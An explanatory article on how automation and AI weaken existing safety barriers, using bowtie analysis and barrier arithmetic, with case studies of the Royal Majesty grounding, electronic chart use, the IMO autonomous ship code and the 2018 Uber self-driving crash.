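# How automation and AI weaken existing safeguards

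## Safety barriers, bowtie diagrams and how a new component can weaken them

A safety barrier is a measure that stops a dangerous situation from becoming an accident, or limits the harm if it does. Examples include a lookout on a ship's bridge, a second nurse who checks a dose before the patient gets it, and an engineer who reads a colleague's code before it goes live. Industries with serious hazards usually put several barriers in a row, so that an accident happens only when all of them fail.

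Workplaces that install new machines already have such barriers. Automation, and now AI, often makes dangerous situations rarer, but it can also make the existing barriers work less well. People may watch a reliable machine less closely, get out of practice at the task it has taken over, or lose the chance to stop it because it can act without their approval. All of this can happen without the machine malfunctioning. Barrier erosion is a decline in how well an existing barrier works, whether or not anyone has recorded it. It can raise the risk of an accident even where the new machine brings no danger of its own.

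Safety engineers often reason about barriers with a bowtie diagram, a chart with causes on the left, harms on the right and a knot in the middle where things go wrong. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to the 1980s, when it appeared at the chemical company ICI and in some Australian courses. It became popular after the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, an explosion on a North Sea oil platform, criticised the industry's poor understanding of its own hazards. The usual vocabulary is that of *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), a handbook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, and the Energy Institute in London. Shipping, aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare use the method too.

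### A bowtie for a ship running aground

Suppose a ferry carries 800 passengers past a rocky shoal every night. That voyage is the *hazard*, which means an activity, operation or material that could cause harm. Nothing has gone wrong yet. Wolters Kluwer's *The bowtie method*, an introduction from a software company, advises analysts to describe a hazard as a normal part of the organisation's work. Manton and colleagues also want the description to include its scale and location. "Shipping" would be too vague to be much use.

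The *top event*, in the middle of the diagram, is the moment people lose control of the hazard. For the ferry, this is when the hull runs onto the shoal. The choice is partly a matter of taste, and an analyst could just as well choose the moment the ferry leaves its safe track. Grounding works as the top event because it doesn't always lead to harm, as a grounded ship may still float off on the next tide with nobody hurt. The *consequences*, on the right, are the harms that could follow: the rocks tear the hull open and the ferry sinks, or fuel oil reaches the coast.

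The left side of the diagram shows the *threats*, the events that could cause the top event. Examples are a cross-current that pushes the ferry towards the shoal and a rudder that jams in the wrong position. Each threat must be enough to cause the grounding by itself if no barrier stops it.

*Barriers* lie on the paths between these elements. The ferry has two barriers against the current. An officer fixes the ship's position from landmarks every few minutes, compares it with the planned track and corrects the heading. Separately, a lookout watches the water ahead and reports a buoy or breaking waves to the captain, who turns or stops the ship. Both are prevention barriers because they act before the top event. Watertight doors and lifeboats are mitigation barriers, which act after the ferry runs aground and may reduce the harm without preventing it entirely.

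A *degradation factor*, called an escalation factor in older texts, is a condition that weakens or defeats a barrier, as fog does to the lookout. A *degradation control* protects the barrier against that condition. An example is a rule that the ferry slows down and posts a second lookout in fog. The diagram shows both on a side branch leading to the barrier, off the main path, because fog contributes to a grounding only by stopping the lookout from seeing the rocks.

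Human error usually belongs on that side branch too. In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a presentation of the handbook, Cowley, Scanlon and colleagues (2018) suggest that anyone tempted to list "human error" as a threat should ask which barrier the error would defeat.

### What counts as a barrier

A measure must pass three tests before it earns a place on the main path: it must be effective, independent and auditable.

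An *effective* prevention barrier can stop the threat on its own. An active barrier, one that has to do something, must be able to detect the problem, decide on a response and act. Crew training is useful, but it is not an effective barrier because training alone cannot turn the ship. A barrier must also work in time. If the current can carry the ferry onto the shoal in eight minutes, a position check every ten minutes is not an effective barrier.

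Barriers are *independent* when no significant cause would weaken two of them together. Such causes include errors by the same person, the loss of a common utility and outside conditions such as weather, according to *How to Perform Bow Tie Analysis*, a guide by the safety consultancy Primatech. This is why the captain, not the navigating officer, answers the lookout on the imaginary ferry. If one officer did both jobs, both barriers would fail when that officer fell asleep, so a strict analyst would count them as one. The failure of several barriers for one shared reason is called common-cause failure.

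A barrier is *auditable* if somebody can check it. The position fixes are auditable because they leave marks and times on a chart. The lookout is harder to audit because a duty roster can prove that someone stood on the bridge, but not that they were looking.

Without the tests, diagrams fill up with entries that look reassuring but aren't barriers. Cowley and colleagues describe a drilling contractor's bowtie with 20 prevention barriers and 32 mitigation barriers, and they suspect that most of these were degradation controls supporting a small number of actual barriers. Manton and colleagues say that the rules, when applied properly, leave between two and five barriers on a path.

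Manton and colleagues distinguish a barrier's strength as designed from its current condition, because a barrier that passed every test when it was designed can be in poor condition years later. Their example is the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded in December 2005. The tank had a switch meant to shut off the flow before the tank overfilled. Some months earlier, workers had taken the switch out of service for maintenance and had not put it back correctly. This weakened the barrier without changing its design or making the petrol more dangerous.

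### New threats and weakened barriers

Suppose the ferry company installs an autopilot that holds the ship on its track and corrects for the current. The autopilot might receive a false position and steer toward the shoal, which is a new threat and gets its own line on the left of the bowtie. The autopilot might also work so well that the officer starts to fix the position only once an hour. This adds no new threat to the diagram, but when the ferry does drift, the officer is less likely to notice in time.

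An analyst who works from a list of hazards will probably find the false position. Such a list usually comes from a hazard study, in which a team goes through the system and asks what could deviate from normal and what would follow. "Autopilot steers the wrong way" is an obvious answer, but "officer checks less often" is a poor one because it has no consequence when the course is otherwise safe.

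Manton and colleagues insist that in a bowtie diagram, the failure of a barrier is not a threat. They give the example of a car whose brakes fail while it is parked in a garage. No accident follows, because the threat is driving at speed. By the same logic, a degradation factor cannot cause a top event. This rule keeps diagrams clear, but it also means that someone who collects only hazards and threats will leave out the factors that weaken barriers.

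The standard methods may also miss this weakening later. Manton and colleagues note that hazard studies assume barriers work as intended, apart from a rough probability of failure. Bowtie analysis can include erosion under degradation factors, but that step is optional in Primatech's procedure. A good team may well ask how the autopilot will change the officer's habits, but they have to think of the question themselves, because nothing in a list of hazards prompts it.

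### The arithmetic

The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a barrier fails when somebody needs it. If the barriers on a path are independent, the frequency of accidents is the frequency of the threat multiplied by each of these probabilities:

accident frequency = threat frequency × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Engineers routinely use this calculation in layer of protection analysis, a method that examines one accident scenario at a time. Purdue University's training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* gives an example in which a control system fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten and a valve fails one time in ten. The estimated accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 per year, or one accident in a thousand years. If the barriers share a cause of failure, accidents can be much more frequent than this estimate.

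In a version of the ferry example with invented numbers, the current pushes the ferry towards the shoal 10 times a year, and the position check and the lookout each fail 10% of the time. The autopilot then cuts these drifts to 2 a year. Its effect on the number of groundings depends on what happens to the barriers.

| | Drifts a year | Position check fails | Lookout fails | Groundings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
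| Before the autopilot | 10 | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| After, barriers unchanged | 2 | 10% | 10% | 0.02 |
| After, position check eroded | 2 | 50% | 10% | 0.1 |
| After, both eroded | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

With both barriers weakened, the ferry runs aground once every two years instead of once every ten, even though the autopilot prevents four out of five drifts. An analyst who updated the drift rate in the formula but kept the old failure rates would have forecast one grounding in fifty years, a rate 25 times too low.

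That mistake is easy to make because layer of protection analysis relies on standard values. The Purdue course allows a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator who responds to an alarm, provided that the alarm sounds, someone is always there to hear it, and that person has procedures, training and about 20 minutes to act. An operator could meet all of these conditions and still be much slower than five years ago because there have been no alarms to respond to.

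The general condition for breaking even follows from dividing the accident frequency after the change by the frequency before it. Write T for the old threat frequency and T′ for the new one, and mark the new failure probabilities in the same way. With two barriers, accidents become rarer only if

(p₁′ / p₁) × (p₂′ / p₂) < T / T′

In words, the combined growth in the barriers' failure rates must be smaller than the factor by which the threats shrink. For the ferry, the right-hand side is 10 / 2 = 5 and the left-hand side is 5 × 5 = 25, so groundings become five times as frequent. If both barriers eroded equally, each failure rate could rise from 10% to only about 22% before groundings became more frequent than they were originally. More barriers make the condition stricter, since each adds another factor on the left. With three barriers that erode equally, a fivefold cut in threats offsets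 a rise from 10% to only about 17% in each failure rate.

The sum must also include any threat that the new component creates, and a threat that meets different barriers needs its own product. The ratio compares only how often accidents happen, so it is enough to judge the change only if accidents are equally severe before and after.

Before the autopilot, the ferry's position check failed once a year, in one drift out of ten. With the autopilot it still fails once a year, but now in one drift out of two. A manager who counts missed drifts will see no change. Only the failure rate per drift shows that the check has become less reliable, and with two drifts a year that rate takes a long time to measure.

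### Six routes of erosion

A new component can erode a barrier in at least six ways:

- The company removes the barrier or switches it off, for example by taking the lookout off the bridge once the autopilot has a good record.
- People watch less closely, so the lookout is still on the bridge but spends less of the night looking at the sea.
- The people who staff the barrier lose the skill, and an officer who has not fixed a position by hand for years does it slowly or gets it wrong.
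- The component overloads the barrier with more alarms, or more work to check, than people can handle.
- The barrier comes to depend on the component, as when the officer checks the ship's position against the same satellite receiver that guides the autopilot.
- The component has permissions that let it bypass the barrier, so that it can change course before anyone has agreed to the change.

A new component can weaken safety barriers in several ways at once. The removal of a barrier is the easiest to spot because someone has to decide on it, while people's attention and skill can decline over years without anyone deciding that they should.

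The classic account of how that happens is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers who think people are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. In practice, these are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

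Automation undermines both manual skill and knowledge of the process. Both fade without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced when an emergency comes. Emergencies also tend to demand more skill than usual, because something is already wrong with the process. An operator who has not been controlling the plant lacks a feel for its current state. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. If so, a barrier can look sound for years after automation is introduced and weaken only when those operators retire.

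Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking a computer's decisions also adds to the operator's workload, which is an early version of the overload route.

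Bainbridge recommended a period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and machines that fail obviously rather than masking a fault until it is out of control. A bowtie analyst would now call these measures degradation controls. Their cost does not fall as the machine improves. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

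The paper argues from earlier studies and industrial experience, so it cannot establish how large the effect will be in a given control room. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used published cases to report that the ironies had persisted despite great improvements in speed and reliability. It added an irony from cloud computing: cheap computing resources can lead to less dependable systems when developers bypass company procedures. This is similar to the permissions route. The later paper acknowledges that published cases cannot show how common these problems are.

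Later research has named three ways that automation can erode the human part of a safeguard. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. (Bainbridge used "deskilled" slightly differently, to describe a job reduced to monitoring and the resulting loss of status.) *Automation complacency* is monitoring a system less because it is usually right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. An officer who stops looking at the autopilot's display is complacent, while one who sees no warning on the display and therefore disregards a buoy in the wrong place shows automation bias.

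Researchers had mostly studied complacency and bias separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed them together and explained both through attention. The review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. On that account, complacency is more a way of dividing limited time than a defect of character, and an officer with fewer other duties should monitor the autopilot better. But an officer with no other duties is still subject to Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

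## The Royal Majesty grounding: satellite navigation and the ship's lookouts

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, off Massachusetts. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, and its officers thought they were in the shipping lanes, about 17 miles further east. The weather was clear, the sea was calm and two lookouts were on duty. No one was injured, and five tugs pulled the ship free a day later. Repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

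The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage from testimony, the ship's records and tests of the equipment. Its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes a failure of the navigation equipment and a series of human checks that could have caught it.

### How the ship left its track

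The ship left the pier in Bermuda at 12:03 on 9 June. About half an hour later the navigator compared the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land. The two positions agreed to within about a mile. At 12:52 the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal. The signal came back briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:11.

The antenna cable had pulled out of its connector. It ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members could trip over it, and somebody had painted over it at least twice. The NTSB could not determine what separated it.

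Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. This method doesn't account for the sideways push of wind and current. The receiver gave a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm, and from then on its small screen showed "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning). It also marked its data as invalid and closed a switch meant to trigger a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

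The autopilot came from another manufacturer, whose designers had expected a GPS receiver without satellite signals to send blank or frozen positions. They had not programmed the autopilot to read the "invalid" mark, so it kept steering by the estimate. An east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship off its track by an average of about half a mile an hour, while the map on the radar screen showed the ship on course.

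The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud warning if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. After the cable came out, however, both positions came from the same compass and speed sensor. This common-cause failure kept the two positions in agreement however far the ship drifted, so the alarm stayed silent.

The NTSB writes that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, but that is the length of the whole voyage. The ship grounded about 33 and a half hours after the first loss of signal.

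### The checks that remained

Loran-C was still working, and after the grounding it gave the correct position. The second officer, who had the last watch, did not use it to check the GPS because he considered it a backup in case the GPS failed, which left him with no good way to find out that the GPS had failed. The chief officer, who had the watch before, testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the ship's drift, which must have been well over ten miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

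The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the master required. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, apparently without noticing the letters "SOL" and "DR" on the same screen. When the master visited the bridge, he compared the chart with the radar map and found that they agreed, because both used the same false position. The marks on the chart would also have satisfied an auditor, even though they no longer provided an independent check on the GPS.

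Buoys gave the crew a way to check the ship's position without GPS. The master asked the chief officer three times about the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston lanes. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy. He could not confirm it by eye because of the glare of the setting sun, and he thought he didn't need to because the target fit the GPS position and the radar map. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the BA buoy. He told the master that the ship had passed the BA buoy and that he had detected it on radar. He did not say that he had never seen it, and the master did not ask.

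The next buoy, BB, never appeared. The master's orders were to call him if a navigation mark did not appear on time, but the second officer twice told the master that he had seen the buoy. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. He had found the buoys by eye and by radar on earlier voyages through the lanes, so he knew how to do the check, but he disregarded its result when it contradicted the GPS.

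The lookouts detected the problem, but the safeguard failed when the second officer had to decide how to respond. At about 20:30 one lookout reported a yellow light to port, and soon afterwards both reported several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lanes and generally not visible from there. Shortly after 22:10 the port lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action. No one told the master about the lights when he came to the bridge.

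The simplest safeguard was a depth alarm, which the officers said they normally set to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. Investigators found it set to 0, the setting used in harbour to stop it from sounding constantly. The ship crossed several areas shallow enough to have triggered the alarm at its normal setting, and the NTSB estimated that it could have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. He could also have displayed the depth on his main screen by pressing a button. Someone had forgotten to change the alarm setting, probably when the ship left its last port, and nobody noticed. The alarm's failure therefore had little to do with GPS.

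Another clue that the ship was off course came by radio at 20:42, when a fishing boat called in English to a cruise ship at a position about 16 miles west of the lanes. The caller intended to say that large cruise ships did not usually go there, but the fishing boats voiced that warning only to one another, in Portuguese. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not answer, since the English call conveyed no urgency and gave a position far from where he believed he was.

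At about 22:20 the ship veered and heeled over. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar, set to a 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The second officer had been using a 6-mile range, which was too short to show the island. The master ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship hit the shoal before the helmsman could respond.

### How the NTSB weighed equipment and people

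The NTSB found fault with both the watchkeeping and the automation. It listed the probable cause as the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. It judged that good watchkeeping near land could have prevented the grounding, and that the ship would probably not have grounded if the automation had been properly designed and suited to the people using it.

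The NTSB concluded that the autopilot's manufacturer should have programmed it to read the "invalid" mark. An autopilot that compared GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they disagreed might also have prevented the accident. The NTSB thought that a failure modes and effects analysis, a study of how each component could fail and what would follow, would probably have exposed these weaknesses. Such an analysis would be less likely to reveal that officers were copying GPS coordinates onto a chart and treating that as a check.

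The NTSB explained the human failures partly by the system's good record. GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the officers may have concluded that they no longer needed a second source. In the NTSB's words, they were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display." They had seen "SOL" and "DR" many times during brief signal dropouts and had perhaps learned to ignore them. Those dropouts usually also set off the autopilot's loud alarm, so the officers came to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, and assumed that the GPS was working whenever the alarm was silent.

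The second officer's training made this worse. He had joined the ship on 1 May and had been standing watches alone for less than three weeks. He had learned the system on the job, mostly while it was working normally, and probably had very little practice with its faults. The autopilot's manual included a warning that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

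In a bowtie diagram, the loose cable produced a new threat, a false position that the autopilot followed. Reliance on GPS was a degradation factor that weakened the hourly plot, the identification of buoys and the response to the lookouts. The evidence that it weakened these checks is strong but indirect. The ship had carried its integrated bridge system since it entered service in 1992, so the officers' checks could not be compared with an earlier period on the same ship. The NTSB inferred the effect of automation from the officers' testimony, similar aviation accidents and laboratory research. The second officer might have made his false report to the master on an older ship too, although he attributed it to the GPS.

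### Electronic charts and lookouts since then

Most commercial ships now navigate with electronic charts, which show the ship's position continuously. The standard type is the electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS). The British Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) and its Danish counterpart, the DMAIB, studied how crews use it. MAIB's September 2021 announcement, *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*, describes interviews with 155 users and observations on 31 ships in European waters.

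The pattern from the *Royal Majesty* persisted. The full study, DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, found that users relied on the system because it was generally reliable. Some thought it counterproductive to check their position by other means because the check so seldom revealed a discrepancy. Only those who had experienced bad chart data or an unannounced loss of satellite positioning fully appreciated the reason for checking. The study also found that officers were losing their skills with paper charts, which made them less able to take over when the electronics failed.

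The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver gave one faint chirp, but ECDIS later produced so many alerts that most operators disabled or ignored them, according to MAIB. Mariners who silence alarms by habit may be no better warned than those who have no alarm. In a 2019 survey that DMAIB quotes, 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them. Among third officers, the most junior rank listed, the figure was 60%.

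The evidence on lookouts is more mixed. Some masters, managers and pilots complained that officers watched the screen instead of looking out of the window. But the investigators on board saw that officers rarely looked at the electronic chart in open water, and became absorbed in it only when there was more on it to follow. One second officer thought he spent at least as much time looking outside as he had with paper charts, because he no longer had to walk to the chart table. The study did not measure where people looked, but Khalique (2024) did, using eye-tracking devices in simulators and on real ships, and reported that bridge displays distracted officers from keeping a lookout.

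Recent accident investigations show that lookouts can also be missing for reasons unrelated to automation. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reviewed 81 collisions, groundings and similar accidents that the agency had investigated since 2009. In 20 of them, an officer had been alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, or somebody had disabled the alarm that detects an incapacitated officer, or both. The reasons included minimal crews and a preference for using sailors for maintenance. Some crews falsified logbooks to hide the practice. These figures cover only ships that had accidents, so they cannot show how much a missing lookout increases the risk of an accident.

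A 2026 report on the collision between the cargo ship *Commodore Goodwill* and the fishing boat *L'Ecume II*, which killed three fishers in 2022, supports the same conclusion. According to Davies (2026), in *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse*, the Bahamas Maritime Authority blamed shift patterns that deprived the crew of sleep and a "normalised" culture of not integrating lookouts. Weak lookouts on modern bridges therefore cannot all be attributed to the electronics.

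### Has electronic navigation made ships safer?

The system may well have reduced groundings overall, even though it weakened some checks. All the users in the joint study said that seeing the ship's position in real time contributed greatly to safety. An officer who plots by hand has to leave the window, and the plot shows where the ship was some minutes ago. The investigators wrote, in a passage quoted by Seatrade Maritime, that officers "presumably" used the time they saved for tasks such as keeping a lookout and verifying the position. The *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin* (2021), from the Australian maritime regulator AMSA, repeated the finding that users thought the system contributed to safe navigation.

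This testimony about usefulness does not establish how many groundings the technology has prevented. Accident reports cannot show this either, because investigators examine ships that ran aground, not those that an electronic chart kept from doing so. A fair comparison would need the number of groundings per voyage before and after the change, adjusted for other improvements in ships and training.

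Electronic navigation could reduce groundings even if crews became worse at catching the errors that remained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it makes ships ten times less likely to stray towards a shoal, while each of two remaining checks fails twice as often. The checks' combined failure rate would rise fourfold, but groundings would still fall by 60%.

Some of that loss is avoidable. An officer can lay the radar image over the electronic chart and see whether the coastline matches. This check takes little effort and does not depend on satellites. DMAIB and its British partner found that some inspectors did not accept it as a way of meeting the position-fixing requirements, and they argued for changing the rules to promote it.

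### The duty to keep a lookout on autonomous ships

Rule 5 of the 1972 international collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight and hearing, and by all other suitable means available. Khalique points out that the regulations do not formally define a "proper lookout". The lack of a definition matters more once a ship may have nobody on board to look or listen.

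The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. The code aims for safety equivalent to that of conventional ships (IMO, 2026). It keeps the collision regulations, including the lookout duty, by referring to them. It also requires the navigation system to "continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships*. The code does not yet set specific standards for interpreting sound signals or radio calls, and most autonomous navigation systems cannot interpret them.

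Continuous monitoring can miss a fault that its sources share. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot continuously checked its position against an estimate from the same instruments. After the grounding, the NTSB asked for bridge systems that compare several independent position receivers and warn the crew when they disagree.

The code also keeps people in charge. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* reports that crew, whether on board or remote, should be able to supervise the system, verify its decisions and override it. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* notes that the master remains responsible for the ship even from ashore. The remote crew therefore have much the same task as the human monitor in a self-driving test car, and the same difficulty staying alert while a machine does the work.

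The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a working group in December 2026 will plan a phase of gathering experience, and that a mandatory code is due to be adopted by July 2030 and to enter into force in January 2032.

Smaller uncrewed craft already work among crewed vessels. On 19 September 2025 the *Iceni Legend*, a 22-metre boat carrying workers to an offshore wind farm, collided with *X18*, an uncrewed survey vessel less than 5 metres long, which sank. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) says the investigation is examining whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other. It gives no findings on the cause.

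## The Uber test car crash: one operator instead of two and a disabled braking system

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber, the ride-hailing company, had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The software was still in development, so an operator sat behind the wheel to take over when it made a mistake.

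The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings, company records and interviews. The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, which is the kind of new threat that a hazard study is useful for finding. Uber had also weakened three barriers that could have made up for this mistake. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, cut the crew from two people to one, and rarely checked the recordings that showed whether that person was watching the road.

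### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Herzberg was crossing from the central median, on the car's left, at a place without a crosswalk. Streetlights lit the road.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
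| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, standing still | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
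| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Software detects an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No change | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed by a few miles per hour before the impact only because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

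The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It based its predictions partly on an object's earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it switched her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", it therefore lost the record of her moving towards the car's lane. Uber also hadn't programmed the software to treat pedestrians away from a crosswalk as likely to cross the road, although the company trained its operators to watch for people who did this.

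Uber built in the one-second delay deliberately. It defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act, but it did not alert the operator. If it could still prevent the crash within those limits after the delay, it braked. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

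Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That fear was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the figures do not show how many of those collisions followed unnecessary braking.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking then, with the force building up no faster than Uber allowed, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more, by a rough calculation. The software had already lost more than four seconds by predicting her path incorrectly.

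### Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo XC90 came standard with City Safety, a system that warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists. In Uber's test cars, it worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took over.

Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle based on video of the crash. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

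This does not mean that she would have had an 85% chance of escaping unhurt, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of movements, and nothing suggests that they were all equally likely. The model also assumed ideal sensors. It can show that the brakes were good enough to avoid the crash once the system had recognised Herzberg, but not whether the system would have recognised a woman with a bicycle at night, which Uber's software failed to do. City Safety worked for pedestrians only up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed when the brakes would have come on. Volvo also had an interest in a good result.

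Physical tests make the simulation more credible. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the Volvo system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had been more confident a year earlier, when Claims Journal (2018) reported his view that the system would have done one or the other.

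Uber and Volvo said that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and the car's brake module could not prioritize between the systems' commands if both tried to brake. These were good reasons not to run both systems unmodified, since conflicting brake commands are themselves dangerous. But Uber solved these problems within nine months of the crash by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system would take priority.

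Until then, Uber needed a substitute for City Safety. Its own software could brake for obstacles, but it was in some ways worse than the system it replaced because of the delay, the limit on braking force and the lack of any braking just to soften a crash. Its emergency braking also relied on the same prediction of Herzberg's path as its normal driving, so both failed when that prediction was wrong. This is a common-cause failure. Volvo's system would have been much more independent because it had its own radar, camera and software.

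With emergency braking switched off, the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, as Uber intended. Federal safety standards did not require emergency braking, so Uber could disable it without violating them.

### The empty passenger seat

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat and used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. Other companies, including General Motors' self-driving affiliate Cruise, kept two people in the car, according to Fortune (2019).

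Uber told the NTSB that the change let it put more test cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person. The tablet may well have replaced the laptop, but a second person might also have seen Herzberg or told the driver to put her phone away. Neither task was among the passenger's listed duties, so a manager who compared the duties before and after the change would have found nothing missing.

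How much protection the second operator provided is unclear, because someone busy with a laptop also looks away from the road. Uber could have tried to find out by comparing one-person and two-person crews before it removed the second operator. Researchers later made a similar comparison when AI replaced one of the two people who read each mammogram. The NTSB does not describe any such comparison by Uber.

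The change also gave the operator more to do, because she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. This extra work did not cause the crash in Tempe, though it may have mattered on other drives. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the impact, but its records show that she last touched it about 19 minutes earlier.

### Recordings that nobody watched

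A camera filmed the operator throughout the trip and showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before she set off. Phone records show that it was streaming a television programme from 9:16 p.m. until after the crash at 9:58. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five.

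An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that such a driver could have seen Herzberg once the road straightened out, 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. In a police test a few nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. This was easier than spotting Herzberg on the night of the crash, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

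The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Watching a programme at the wheel also broke a rule that Uber had taught her. Complacency can help explain why she felt safe enough to break it, since few people would try to follow a television programme in a car they had to steer themselves.

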